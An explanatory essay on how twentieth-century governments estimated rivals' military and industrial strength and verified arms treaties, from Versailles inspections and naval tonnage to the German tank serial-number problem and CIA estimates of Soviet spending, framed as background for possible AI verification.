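# How states measured armies, industry and nuclear arsenals, and whether those methods work for AI

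## What is the difference between estimating a state's power and verifying it?

Governments learn how strong their rivals are in two ways. They estimate a rival's strength by judging it from outside, without the rival's agreement, and they verify by checking whether a state is keeping a commitment or has made a true declaration. In the twentieth century, intelligence services did most of the estimating, and inspectors working under arms control treaties did much of the verifying. Researchers now ask whether either method would work for artificial intelligence (AI).

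During the Second World War, Allied analysts wanted to know how many tanks German factories were building each month. Germany kept this secret, so they estimated it from the evidence they could get, including the serial numbers on captured tanks. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors began visiting Soviet missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the two countries had agreed to destroy their medium-range ground-launched missiles. The inspectors counted what was at each base and checked it against a list the Soviet government had drawn up, so they did not have to estimate how strong the Soviet Union was.

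Verifying compliance with a treaty is therefore a narrower task than estimating a state's power. Milburn and Watman (1979) called this the principle of relevance in *SALT II*, a paper on that year's US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons. A verifier needs to check only the features of a rival's forces that the treaty limits, so the checking can be less precise than military intelligence has to be. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, similarly notes that much of what intelligence services collect helps in judging an adversary but has no bearing on whether it is complying with a treaty.

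In practice, estimating and verifying share equipment and results. States use satellites, radars and listening posts, which treaties call national technical means, for both, and would run them even without a treaty. On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected site, happen only where a state has agreed to them. The inspectors' findings also improve estimates. In the late 1980s the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and worried about a hidden stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, fifteen years of counting under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) removed most of that worry.

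### Proxies and counting rules

Nobody can observe power directly. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, treats it as a capacity to prevail against resistance, which depends on who is resisting and under what circumstances. Kitchen warns against confusing this capacity with the soldiers, guns and money that help produce it. But estimators mostly have to count those things and use proxies, which are countable stand-ins for what they want to know, such as steel output for military power.

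Military spending is a common but poor proxy for a state's power. Because it measures inputs, cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement raise it without adding usable weapons. It also leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a flawed proxy too. In 2014 Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight because statisticians changed how they calculated it. Kitchen points out that Nigeria's power would also have almost doubled under many of the formulas scholars use to measure national power.

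Verifiers have one advantage, since the parties to a treaty can agree beforehand on what to count. Each side makes a declaration of what it holds and where. The parties interpret these declarations using counting rules, which are agreed conventions for what counts as one unit and for how much. Without such rules, declarations can't be checked. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but did not define such a warhead, so each side announced whatever number it chose and neither could confirm the other's.

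Even a clear rule may count the wrong thing. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for Congress by its scientific advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, described the draft of START. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles was to count as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The nominal ceiling was 6,000 warheads, but the counting rules allowed several thousand more. An inspector could have confirmed every figure under that treaty and still not known how many warheads the other side could deliver. Verification therefore doesn't solve the proxy problem, because it only checks the proxy that negotiators agreed on.

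### False declarations and mistaken checks

A declaration must be correct, meaning that its entries are true, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. The INF Treaty tested both requirements, and *Presidential Report to the Congress*, by the physicist Hafemeister, reviews the record. In the summer of 1988, the Soviet data contained some errors, which the Soviets corrected. Inspectors can resolve errors of this kind by visiting the listed sites.

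It is harder to verify that a declaration is complete. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty banned, and the United States learned that there were SS-23s in Eastern Europe. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 of them, none of which the Soviet Union had declared. That was equal to about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union declared and destroyed, but only 239 of those were SS-23s, so nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s had been undeclared. The Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister adds that the American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

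Verification can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by accusing a state that is complying. The United States raised a false alarm over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests. American analysts inferred the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, correcting for the difference in geology between the Soviet test site and the one in Nevada. Their correction was too small, so the Soviet tests looked too large. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department in 1987, recalls that six government bodies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably cheated. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. American instruments measured an explosion at the Soviet site in 1988, and the first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

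It is difficult to reduce missed violations and false alarms at the same time. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that a government that wants to catch every minor breach must watch more closely and widely, and will inevitably raise more false alarms. If it ignores small signals to avoid false alarms, it will miss more real cheating.

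### The standard that replaced certainty

Evidence can prove a violation, but it can never prove total compliance, because something may always remain unseen. Amrom Katz, an American sceptic of arms control, put it this way: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass replies that this is a tautology. It would be true of any state, honest or not, and no discovery could disprove it.

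A good track record is limited evidence that a verification system works, because failures that nobody discovered would not be in the record. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three families of nuclear agreements and found that the strongest system in each had no known major failure. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists already avoided the word "verifiability" because it sounded absolute. They spoke instead of "adequacy", with five levels of confidence from high to very low.

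The idea of "adequate verification" came out of the first US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms. In 1969 President Nixon wrote to his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, that he would accept limits on American forces only once he was sure of detecting Soviet breaches in sufficient time (*Letter From President Nixon to the Director*). Congress wrote the phrase into law in 1977. By then, Krass reports, its working definition was that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

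Harold Brown, the defence secretary, defended the 1979 treaty before the Senate with an argument he called a "double bind". He argued that cheating too small to be noticed would bring no military gain worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. Milburn and Watman supported this with arithmetic. A new weapon has to go through development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors had some chance of detecting each stage. If that chance was only one in two, the probability of missing all four stages would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This is correct only if the stages are independent. The true figure would be higher if a state used one good method of concealment at all four.

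The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, arguing that the Soviet Union broke treaty provisions even where it gained nothing militarily and that the United States should be able to catch those breaches too. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the new standard still focused on military significance. During the INF hearings, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", in time to deny the other side the benefit. Four years later, Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition for START and added that the system should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

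Both versions of the standard allow some hidden weapons. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told the senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden a few missiles, but that without flight tests the Soviets would trust those missiles less every year. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former director of the CIA, said the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not "an effective military force".

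The main difficulty is deciding which violations are "significant". The Office of Technology Assessment found that both American parties accepted timely detection of militarily significant violations as the minimum, but agreed much less on what would make a violation significant. Krass gives the example of a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material. Its proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. One per cent a year is small relative to the stockpile, but it was enough material for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown remarked that any president who defended such an allowance would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

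How much cheating matters also depends on how many weapons each side has. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspection must tighten as arsenals shrink, because ten secret warheads matter far more next to an arsenal of 50 than one of 5,000. Krass accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it works as a general rule. Arsenals grew substantially after 1961, so by Wiesner's reasoning the demand for inspection should have fallen. Instead, it became more stringent as distrust grew along with the weapons.

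There is no agreed figure for how likely verification must be to detect cheating. A government that wants assurance may ask for a 90 per cent chance of detection, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter a cheater. Disagreement over which figure to use is partly a political dispute about how far to trust the other side.

### Four questions to ask of any method

Methods of estimation and verification are easier to compare if one asks the same four things of each.

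- What does it count? It may be tanks leaving a factory, missiles on a list, kilograms of plutonium or money in a budget.
- How can anyone see it? Some objects are visible from orbit. Others are visible only from inside a building, and some only in records that the state itself keeps.
- How tightly is the count tied to the power that matters? A missile that inspectors have watched being destroyed can hit nothing, so under the INF Treaty the tie was close. It was looser for START's bombers, and for GDP it is very loose.
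- How soon would cheating show? The answer means something only beside the time that the other side needs to respond. The danger is breakout, a dash from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can react. The draft of START probably would not have limited the production and storage of some long-range missiles, so a state could have built up a reserve quite legally and broken the treaty only on the day it began to deploy them.

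### Some terms from AI

In AI, a chip is a specialised processor that does the arithmetic behind a model, and developers install chips by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A training run produces a model by using data to adjust its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models.

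## How were armies and navies counted and inspected?

Three twentieth-century treaties set numerical limits on ordinary armies and navies, but they differed greatly in how much inspection they allowed. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) opened all of Germany to foreign inspectors. The Washington naval treaty (1922) had no inspectors. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) required each state to accept a quota of inspections.

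### Germany after Versailles

The Versailles treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men in ten divisions, with no more than 4,000 officers. It ended conscription, dissolved the General Staff that had planned Germany's campaigns, and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. Tables in the treaty set how many rifles, machine guns and field guns the army could keep, and Germany had to surrender the rest.

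The victors set up commissions for land, sea and air to supervise this. The most important was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, under the French general Charles Nollet. Article 205 entitled inspectors to go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked (reprinted with notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Germany paid their costs. Tanner (1992), in a history of the regime for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, summarizes the rule as "anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal".

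Germany first had to declare where it kept its weapons and ammunition and which factories made them. Inspectors visited to check the declaration. Germany then brought the surplus to places the Commission chose and destroyed it while inspectors watched. The Commission also identified the factories that could keep making arms, and supervised the destruction or conversion of the others.

Tanner puts the inspectorate at about 400 officers and another 1,000 support staff. They carried out 33,381 control missions in the 39½ months when inspections were running, or about 28 a day. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aircraft. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* reproduces higher figures from a speech by Hitler in March 1935, which listed 6 million rifles and carbines,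 130,558 machine guns and 15,714 aircraft. Deliveries after 1922 may explain part of the difference. Hitler also had a motive for stressing how thoroughly Germany had disarmed, since he brought back conscription the same day.

These totals show how much Germany gave up, but the Allies never found out how much it had started with. The treaty came into force in January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice. By then, hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians, and the German government said it had destroyed others with no Allied officer present. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, reports that the Allies were still asking in September 1922 for figures on what Germany had held at the armistice. Without those figures, the Commission could confirm that declared weapons were gone, but not that Germany had declared everything.

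The inspectors also had to decide what to count. The treaty required Germany to surrender surplus "war material" but did not define the term. General Morgan, a British member of the Commission, asked whether it included field kitchens or lorries. Nitrogen compounds were used in both fertiliser and gunpowder, and sporting rifles were made on practically the same machines as army rifles. By 1924 inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them. General Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, admitted that in wartime Germany could convert them back to making weapons.

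Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they were still sometimes kept out. A German liaison officer was supposed to accompany them, and when the officer failed to appear, a barracks commander had an excuse to turn them away. Other officers referred questions to higher authority, or warned that crowds would attack the inspectors. The Commission responded by paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped it find. At one factory in Saxony, inspectors discovered 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns.

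In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Germany refused to work with French or Belgian inspectors, and inspections stopped for almost two years. They resumed in September 1924 with an inspection of the whole country, which took five months and more than 2,000 visits. Tanner, relying on an earlier German study, reports that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the disarmament terms.

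Every term counts equally in that percentage. In January 1925 the Allies listed Germany's remaining breaches: the General Staff had reappeared under another name, the army was training short-term recruits, some factories had not converted, and Germany still had surplus weapons and a police force organised on military lines. The Allies considered these serious enough to keep their troops in the northern Rhineland for another year.

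### What the inspectors could not reach

The treaty did not limit Germany's military spending. Marshal Foch, the French commander who headed the Allies' military committee, had proposed in January 1919 that the Allies control Germany's military and industrial budgets, but the negotiators left this out. Germany could therefore spend freely on research and design. One result was the "pocket battleship". The treaty capped such ships at 10,000 tons, and German designers saved weight by welding the hull, which let them fit six 11-inch guns. Other navies' cruisers of the same nominal size carried 8-inch guns.

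Inspectors could go anywhere in Germany but had no right to follow Germans abroad. The German army opened an air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union in 1924 and had trained about 120 fighter pilots there by 1933. The arms firm Krupp set up a Dutch company in 1922 to keep its submarine designers at work, and prototypes built in Spain and Finland became the models for Germany's later U-boats. Burns and Urquidi doubt that making banned weapons abroad through private firms broke the treaty.

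The Commission closed on 31 January 1927, with a dispute over fortifications on Germany's eastern border still unresolved. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch had announced Germany's full compliance, but called that untrue and judged that the Allies had settled for enough disarmament to keep France safe.

### Did inspection fail, or enforcement?

Historians disagree about this record. Keiger (2006), in *Limiting arms, enforcing limits*, compares Germany with Iraq after 1991 and argues that Germany could defy the inspectors because they lacked their own intelligence and means of verification. Keiger also blames Germany's incomplete defeat and the quarrels among the victors. Burns and Urquidi, using captured German documents, maintain that the Commission detected every significant evasion and that the Allies failed to act on what they knew.

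Burns and Urquidi go too far in their claims about detection. By their own account, German officers were in contact with the Soviets during 1921, but the arrangements became public only in 1926. They also concede that people who break treaties may leave no written record. In February 1927, a month after the inspectors left, the head of the German army told the cabinet that the army had about 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. The rifles were only about 6 per cent of the number destroyed, but they were enough to arm the permitted army three times over.

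The same briefing also contains evidence in the inspectors' favor, since the ammunition would have lasted only one day of battle and Germany had no tanks or gas weapons. In 1931 the army still had only ten tanks in operation and 70 aircraft. The Commission had failed to recover a large stock of small arms, but Germany still lacked the heavy weapons it would have needed to attack France.

The case that enforcement failed is better documented. In late 1926, German social democrats leaked to the *Manchester Guardian* that the German army had been making aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Within days, the Allies agreed to withdraw the Commission anyway.

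After 1927 the Allies relied on military attachés, spies and the German press, and still learned a great deal. In October 1933 the French General Staff put the German army at about 140,000 men. Burns and Urquidi consider this quite accurate, although the two later reconstructions they print differ by 50,000 men. France compiled a dossier on German rearmament, and the British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of it. But Britain did not want to upset the disarmament talks in Geneva, and pressed France not to take the matter to the League of Nations.

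The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, gave another reason: Britain's information came from secret sources, and the government was unwilling to offer it as proof. A control commission could have produced proof publicly and officially. Governments had largely replaced inspection with estimation to learn what Germany was doing, but estimation did not give them evidence they could show others.

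### Warships without inspectors

The Washington naval treaty halted a battleship-building race among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It limited the total weight of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

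A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It varies with the load, so the parties had to agree on which load to count. They chose "standard displacement", the displacement of a ship that is complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, stores and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, since they would otherwise have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

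Battleships seemed easy to count because they took years to build, in a few yards that attachés and journalists knew well, and called at foreign ports once at sea. The treaty required each party to tell the others when it laid down a replacement capital ship, and to state the ship's displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline). It provided no inspectors to check the figures.

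Observers could learn little about ships' weights by counting them. One can estimate a ship's weight, or displacement, by multiplying its length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline) in feet, multiplying by the fraction of that box the hull fills, and dividing by 35, the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton. A cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, with a draught of 20 feet and a hull that fills half the box, displaces 600 × 60 × 20 × 0.5 ÷ 35, or about 10,300 tons. If its draught is actually 18 inches greater, it displaces about 11,100 tons. An observer on the quay could see the waterline but did not know how much fuel was on board, so could not easily tell whether a ship sat low because the ship itself was heavy or because it was fully fuelled.

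Several governments understated their tonnage:

- Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons. In 1936 an explosion forced one of them, the *Gorizia*, into dry dock at Gibraltar, where the British were able to establish that it was well over the limit.
- Japan announced its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, under a follow-on treaty of 1930 that did limit total cruiser tonnage. The finished ships displaced roughly 11,000.
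- Germany, which had agreed naval limits with Britain in 1935, announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons. It came out at nearly 42,000. Burns and Urquidi note that two other German battleships, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, grew from an authorised 26,000 tons to 31,000.

The United States stretched the rules more openly. It listed the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, using a clause on modernising existing ships to leave out about 3,000 tons of protection.

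None of these governments could have concealed an extra battleship, so the treaty's limit on the number of large ships was fairly safe without inspectors. Its limits on the size of each ship depended on honest declarations. Checking them would have taken little inspection, since a single visit to a dry dock revealed that the *Gorizia* was over the size limit.

### Tanks and guns in Europe

In the 1980s NATO feared a surprise attack by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which had far more tanks in Europe. In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the equipment that such an attack would need. The treaty covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals and set the same ceilings for both alliances.

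| Category | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The negotiators defined each category by physical characteristics, which avoided the trouble that the term "war material" had caused in the 1920s. A battle tank, for example, weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 mm that could turn through a full circle. Artillery had a calibre of at least 100 mm.

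Every year each state gave the others a list of its equipment, broken down by unit and location. Inspectors then visited a sample. A state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days, 10 per cent a year while it was making its reductions, and 15 per cent a year in the long run. The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the team named the site only after it arrived in the country. Inspectors could also ask to search areas not on the list, though the host could refuse.

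A sample of this size is much more likely to expose widespread cheating than a single false entry. Suppose a state declares 200 units and inspectors choose 30 of them at random. If one unit's entry is false, the inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of visiting that unit that year. If ten entries are false, they have about an 80 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those units. To detect the cheating, they must also recognise during the visit that the entry is false.

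By November 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Other states could send inspectors to watch the destruction, and those visits did not count against the quota. The most serious dispute was over Soviet weapons outside the count. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. Western governments objected, and in June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the divisions' weapons and to destroy or convert some of those beyond the Urals.

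The treaty broke down because of political disputes that inspectors could not have settled. It limited the forces of each alliance, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. The parties signed an updated version with national limits in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. The United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data in 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

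### Fighting quality

All three treaties counted things of very different value as equal. Under the 1990 treaty, a Soviet T-55, a design from the 1950s, counted as much toward the tank limit as a new American M1. Inspectors did not record how well the crews had trained or how long the spare parts would last.

The German army of the 1920s took full advantage of this. Burns and Urquidi conclude that it gained far more strength from legal means, such as careful selection of recruits, good command and discipline, than from its violations. Some writers have claimed that 40,000 of its 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers, many of them training to become officers. Non-commissioned officers made up about 6 per cent of the imperial army in 1914. In 1926 the Allies limited them to a quarter of the enlisted ranks. The benefit had limits, however. After Hitler decided late in 1933 to treble the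 army, it took about 18 months to reach that size because equipment was short. The army also had far too few trained staff officers.

Counting men could also make Germany look stronger than it was. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 men with military training, a figure that included the Nazi party's paramilitaries. Many of these men drilled only at weekends and had nothing heavier than small arms. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, French leaders did not realise how much stronger their own army was than Germany's.

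## How did governments estimate a rival's industrial output?

Germany's enemies again overestimated its industrial output during the Second World War. In August 1942, American and British intelligence agencies believed that German factories were making about 1,550 tanks a month. The Allies learned from German records after the war that the true figure was 342.

During World War II, analysts usually estimated German output in one of two ways. Some took Germany's prewar output and assumed that it had grown as British or American output had. Others estimated how many divisions the German army had and multiplied by the equipment each division was supposed to carry. Spies and prisoners also reported on particular factories, but they contradicted one another so often that an analyst could find support for almost any figure. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence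 in World War II*, report that analysts then chose whatever seemed reasonable to them, so the estimate depended on their preconceptions.

### Counting from serial numbers

Early in 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to try a different method, using serial numbers to estimate German output. German manufacturers stamped these numbers on their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. Where the numbers ran in sequence, analysts could also use them to work out how many items a factory had made.

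Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures four at random, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The factory has made at least 60 tanks, and the gaps between the captured numbers help estimate how many more it has made. There are 18 missing numbers below 19, another 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 missing numbers in four gaps, or an average of 14 per gap. The gap above 60 should, on average, be as large as the others, so the best guess is 60 + 14 = 74 tanks.

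The same reasoning works for any sample. If there are *k* captured tanks and the highest number is *m*, then *m* − *k* numbers below it are missing. They are spread over *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, which equals *m*/*k* − 1. Adding one such gap to the highest number gives the estimated total, *N*:

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Statisticians now call this the German tank problem. With only four captured tanks, the estimate in this example would typically be off by about 15 tanks in either direction. But even four tanks are enough to make a large exaggeration implausible. If the factory had made 150 tanks, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that all four captured tanks had numbers of 60 or below.

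Real German tanks were harder to count because their serial numbers had gaps. Each type had its own series, in which each manufacturer received one or more bands of numbers and did not always use them up. A new model also started at a fresh block of 100, even if the previous block was not full. The analysts discovered this from the last two digits of about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of which they found in captured log books, repair records and spare-parts lists. If manufacturers had filled every block, about a quarter of these numbers would have ended in 76 to 100. Among Mark II tanks, only 10 per cent did, while 42 per cent ended in 1 to 25. The analysts used these proportions to work out how much of each block the manufacturers had filled.

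*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024), a mathematical paper on rivals with several plants, compares estimates made with and without information about such gaps. When the sample is small relative to the number of gaps, this information reduces the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, by several orders of magnitude.

Ruggles and Brodie compared the serial-number estimates of monthly tank production with the earlier intelligence figures and with the records of the German armaments ministry:

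| Date | Serial-number estimate | Intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate for one month in 1940 was almost 40 per cent too high, while the intelligence estimate for the same month was more than eight times the true figure.

The analysts had tried the technique on tyres before they applied it to tanks. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000 tyres from German aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tyre carried a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year of manufacture. The makers had designed the code only to hide a tyre's age from customers. The Fulda company's twelve letters for the months spelled "Fulda Munster", and Dunlop's spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards.

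The analysts matched dates to serial numbers and estimated that Germany made 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. The actual monthly average for that year was 186,100. Earlier Allied intelligence estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million a month. Aircraft tyres were about 15 per cent of German production but nearly 60 per cent of the sample, because so many came from crashed planes. Treating the sample as random would have badly distorted the estimates, so the analysts studied aircraft and truck tyres separately.

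Tyres later helped Allied analysts count tanks. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, army intelligence worried about rumours that Germany was building large numbers of a new tank, the Mark V or Panther. The analysts had only two to examine. Each ran on 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre bore the number of the mould that had shaped it. On the newer tank, about 20 tyres came from one company, and the highest mould number among them was 77. From this, the analysts estimated that the company had about 80 moulds (77 + 77/20 − 1). British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce, and the analysts allowed for replacement tyres. They concluded that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, assuming the moulds were working at full capacity, and the actual figure was 276.

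### Where the markings misled

The technique failed badly for assault guns, which were guns mounted on tank chassis. The estimates were 18 per cent too low for 1940 and 1941, 71 per cent too low for 1942 and 62 per cent too low for 1943. The 1942 and 1943 estimates were so low because the teams who collected markings in the field had neglected these vehicles (one collector was known for favouring Panther tanks), and the analysts had no examples of many types.

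The analysts knew that the assault-gun figures were doubtful. Colleagues estimating production of the guns themselves had reached a much higher figure, which turned out to be accurate, but the division did not adopt it. Better collection would have helped, as would taking the disagreement between the two estimates seriously.

The analysts made the opposite error with the V-1 flying bomb. Its final assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so they counted components such as fuel controls. This worked at first. They estimated that Germany had made 13,000 bombs by the time it launched the first one at England, and German documents and interviews later suggested about 12,000. For June and July 1944 they estimated another 18,000, but Germany had probably completed no more than 6,000.

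The estimate was three times too high because German factories had run short of sheet metal for final assembly. They kept making components at the planned rate, and the components piled up. The analysts could see that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than it seemed to be making, but could not explain the difference during the war. Ruggles and Brodie expected that manufacturers would eventually have cut back on components, exposing the mistake, but production ended only about three months into the shortage. Anyone who counts AI chips to judge a country's computing power could make the same error if the chips were sitting unused for lack of buildings or electricity.

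The first estimate for the V-2 rocket was also poor, at no fewer than 670 when Germany had made 1,900. Analysts missed the experimental models because these had a separate series of serial numbers and Germany had never fired them at England or Belgium. Analysts could use serial numbers to estimate the size of a series, but not to learn that another series existed. Later estimates, which covered only new production, were off by at most 17 per cent.

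### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

After the war the United States wanted to know how much the Soviet Union was spending on its armed forces. The Soviet government published a defence budget, but Western experts did not trust it. In 1968 the published budget rose by about 15 per cent, but these experts thought the real increase was probably half that.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore made its own estimate, using what it called the building-block method. Analysts counted the components of the Soviet military effort, including soldiers, ships, aircraft, missiles, buildings and maintenance, then gave each component a price and added up the results. The agency's computer model for this was the Strategic Cost Analysis Model, or SCAM (Long 2018, *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*).

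The total depended heavily on which country's prices the analysts used. In a hypothetical example, one country has 4 million soldiers and 2,000 aircraft, and its rival has 2 million soldiers and 4,000 aircraft. In the rival country, a soldier costs $10,000 a year and an aircraft $10 million. At those prices, each side's forces cost $60 billion. The first country conscripts its soldiers and pays them little, so a soldier there costs 2,000 rubles and an aircraft 10 million rubles. At those prices, the first country's forces cost 28 billion rubles and its rival's cost 44 billion. The first country's forces are therefore equal to its rival's when measured in the rival's prices, but more than a third smaller when measured in its own.

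The CIA made estimates in both dollars and rubles. Dollar estimates showed what it would cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet defence effort, and the CIA warned in 1977 that they did not measure what the Soviet Union actually spent. Ruble estimates were meant to show how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy. As expected, the Soviet effort looked larger in dollars. The former CIA economist Noren reports in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that for 1973 to 1987 the Soviet effort exceeded the American one by 21 per cent in dollars but only 7 per cent in rubles.

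The Pentagon preferred the dollar figures. In 1977 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, called them "the best, single aggregated measure" of the two countries' efforts. Successive administrations used them to argue for larger defence budgets. In the 1980s the dollar cost of Soviet programmes fell below that of American ones, and the comparisons became less popular.

### The revision of 1976

In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had greatly underestimated Soviet defence spending. It now put the figure for 1975 at 55–60 billion rubles, when a year earlier it had said 34 billion. It also raised its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy going to defence from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent.

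About 90 per cent of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from better information about prices and costs. The agency had found hardly any new weapons. If a country has 100 tanks and an analyst learns that each cost twice as much as previously thought, the estimated spending doubles but the number of tanks stays the same. The revision meant that the Soviet Union was making a greater sacrifice to get the same forces, which could be read as evidence of its determination or of its inefficiency.

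Many people in Washington decided that they could not trust the CIA to estimate Soviet spending. Noren finds this unfortunate, because American intelligence was getting much better at the time at counting Soviet forces and describing their weapons. But the criticism of the price data was fair. A committee chaired by the economist James Millar later reviewed the agency's work for Congress. It approved of most of the economic analysis but found that the defence estimates relied on little data and questionable methods.

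A second mistake, about the trend in spending, lasted longer. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year since 1970, and for several years the agency expected that rate to continue. It did not announce until 1983 that Soviet purchases of weapons had stopped growing in about 1976. By then President Reagan's military build-up was under way, and Noren recalls that senior officials in the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the new estimates.

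Nobody ever settled how large the Soviet defence burden was. Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, began *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union* with a poem that includes the line "We'd choose a measure if we knew how!" In 1986 the CIA put the burden at 16 to 18 per cent for the late 1970s and early 1980s, after it started to include related costs such as aid to Soviet allies. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis in the early 1980s, "instinctively" thought it was somewhere between 25 and 40 per cent. Writing after the Soviet collapse, the Russian historian Irina Bystrova estimated that the military-industrial complex accounted for about 25 per cent of GDP in the 1980s. These figures differ partly because they cover different things.

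### How large was the Soviet economy?

To estimate the burden, the CIA also needed to know the size of the whole economy. Soviet statistics were little help, because factory managers met their quotas in ways that made the figures meaningless. In an example Long repeats, planners measured glassmakers' output by area, so the glassmakers made thinner glass, and more of it broke.

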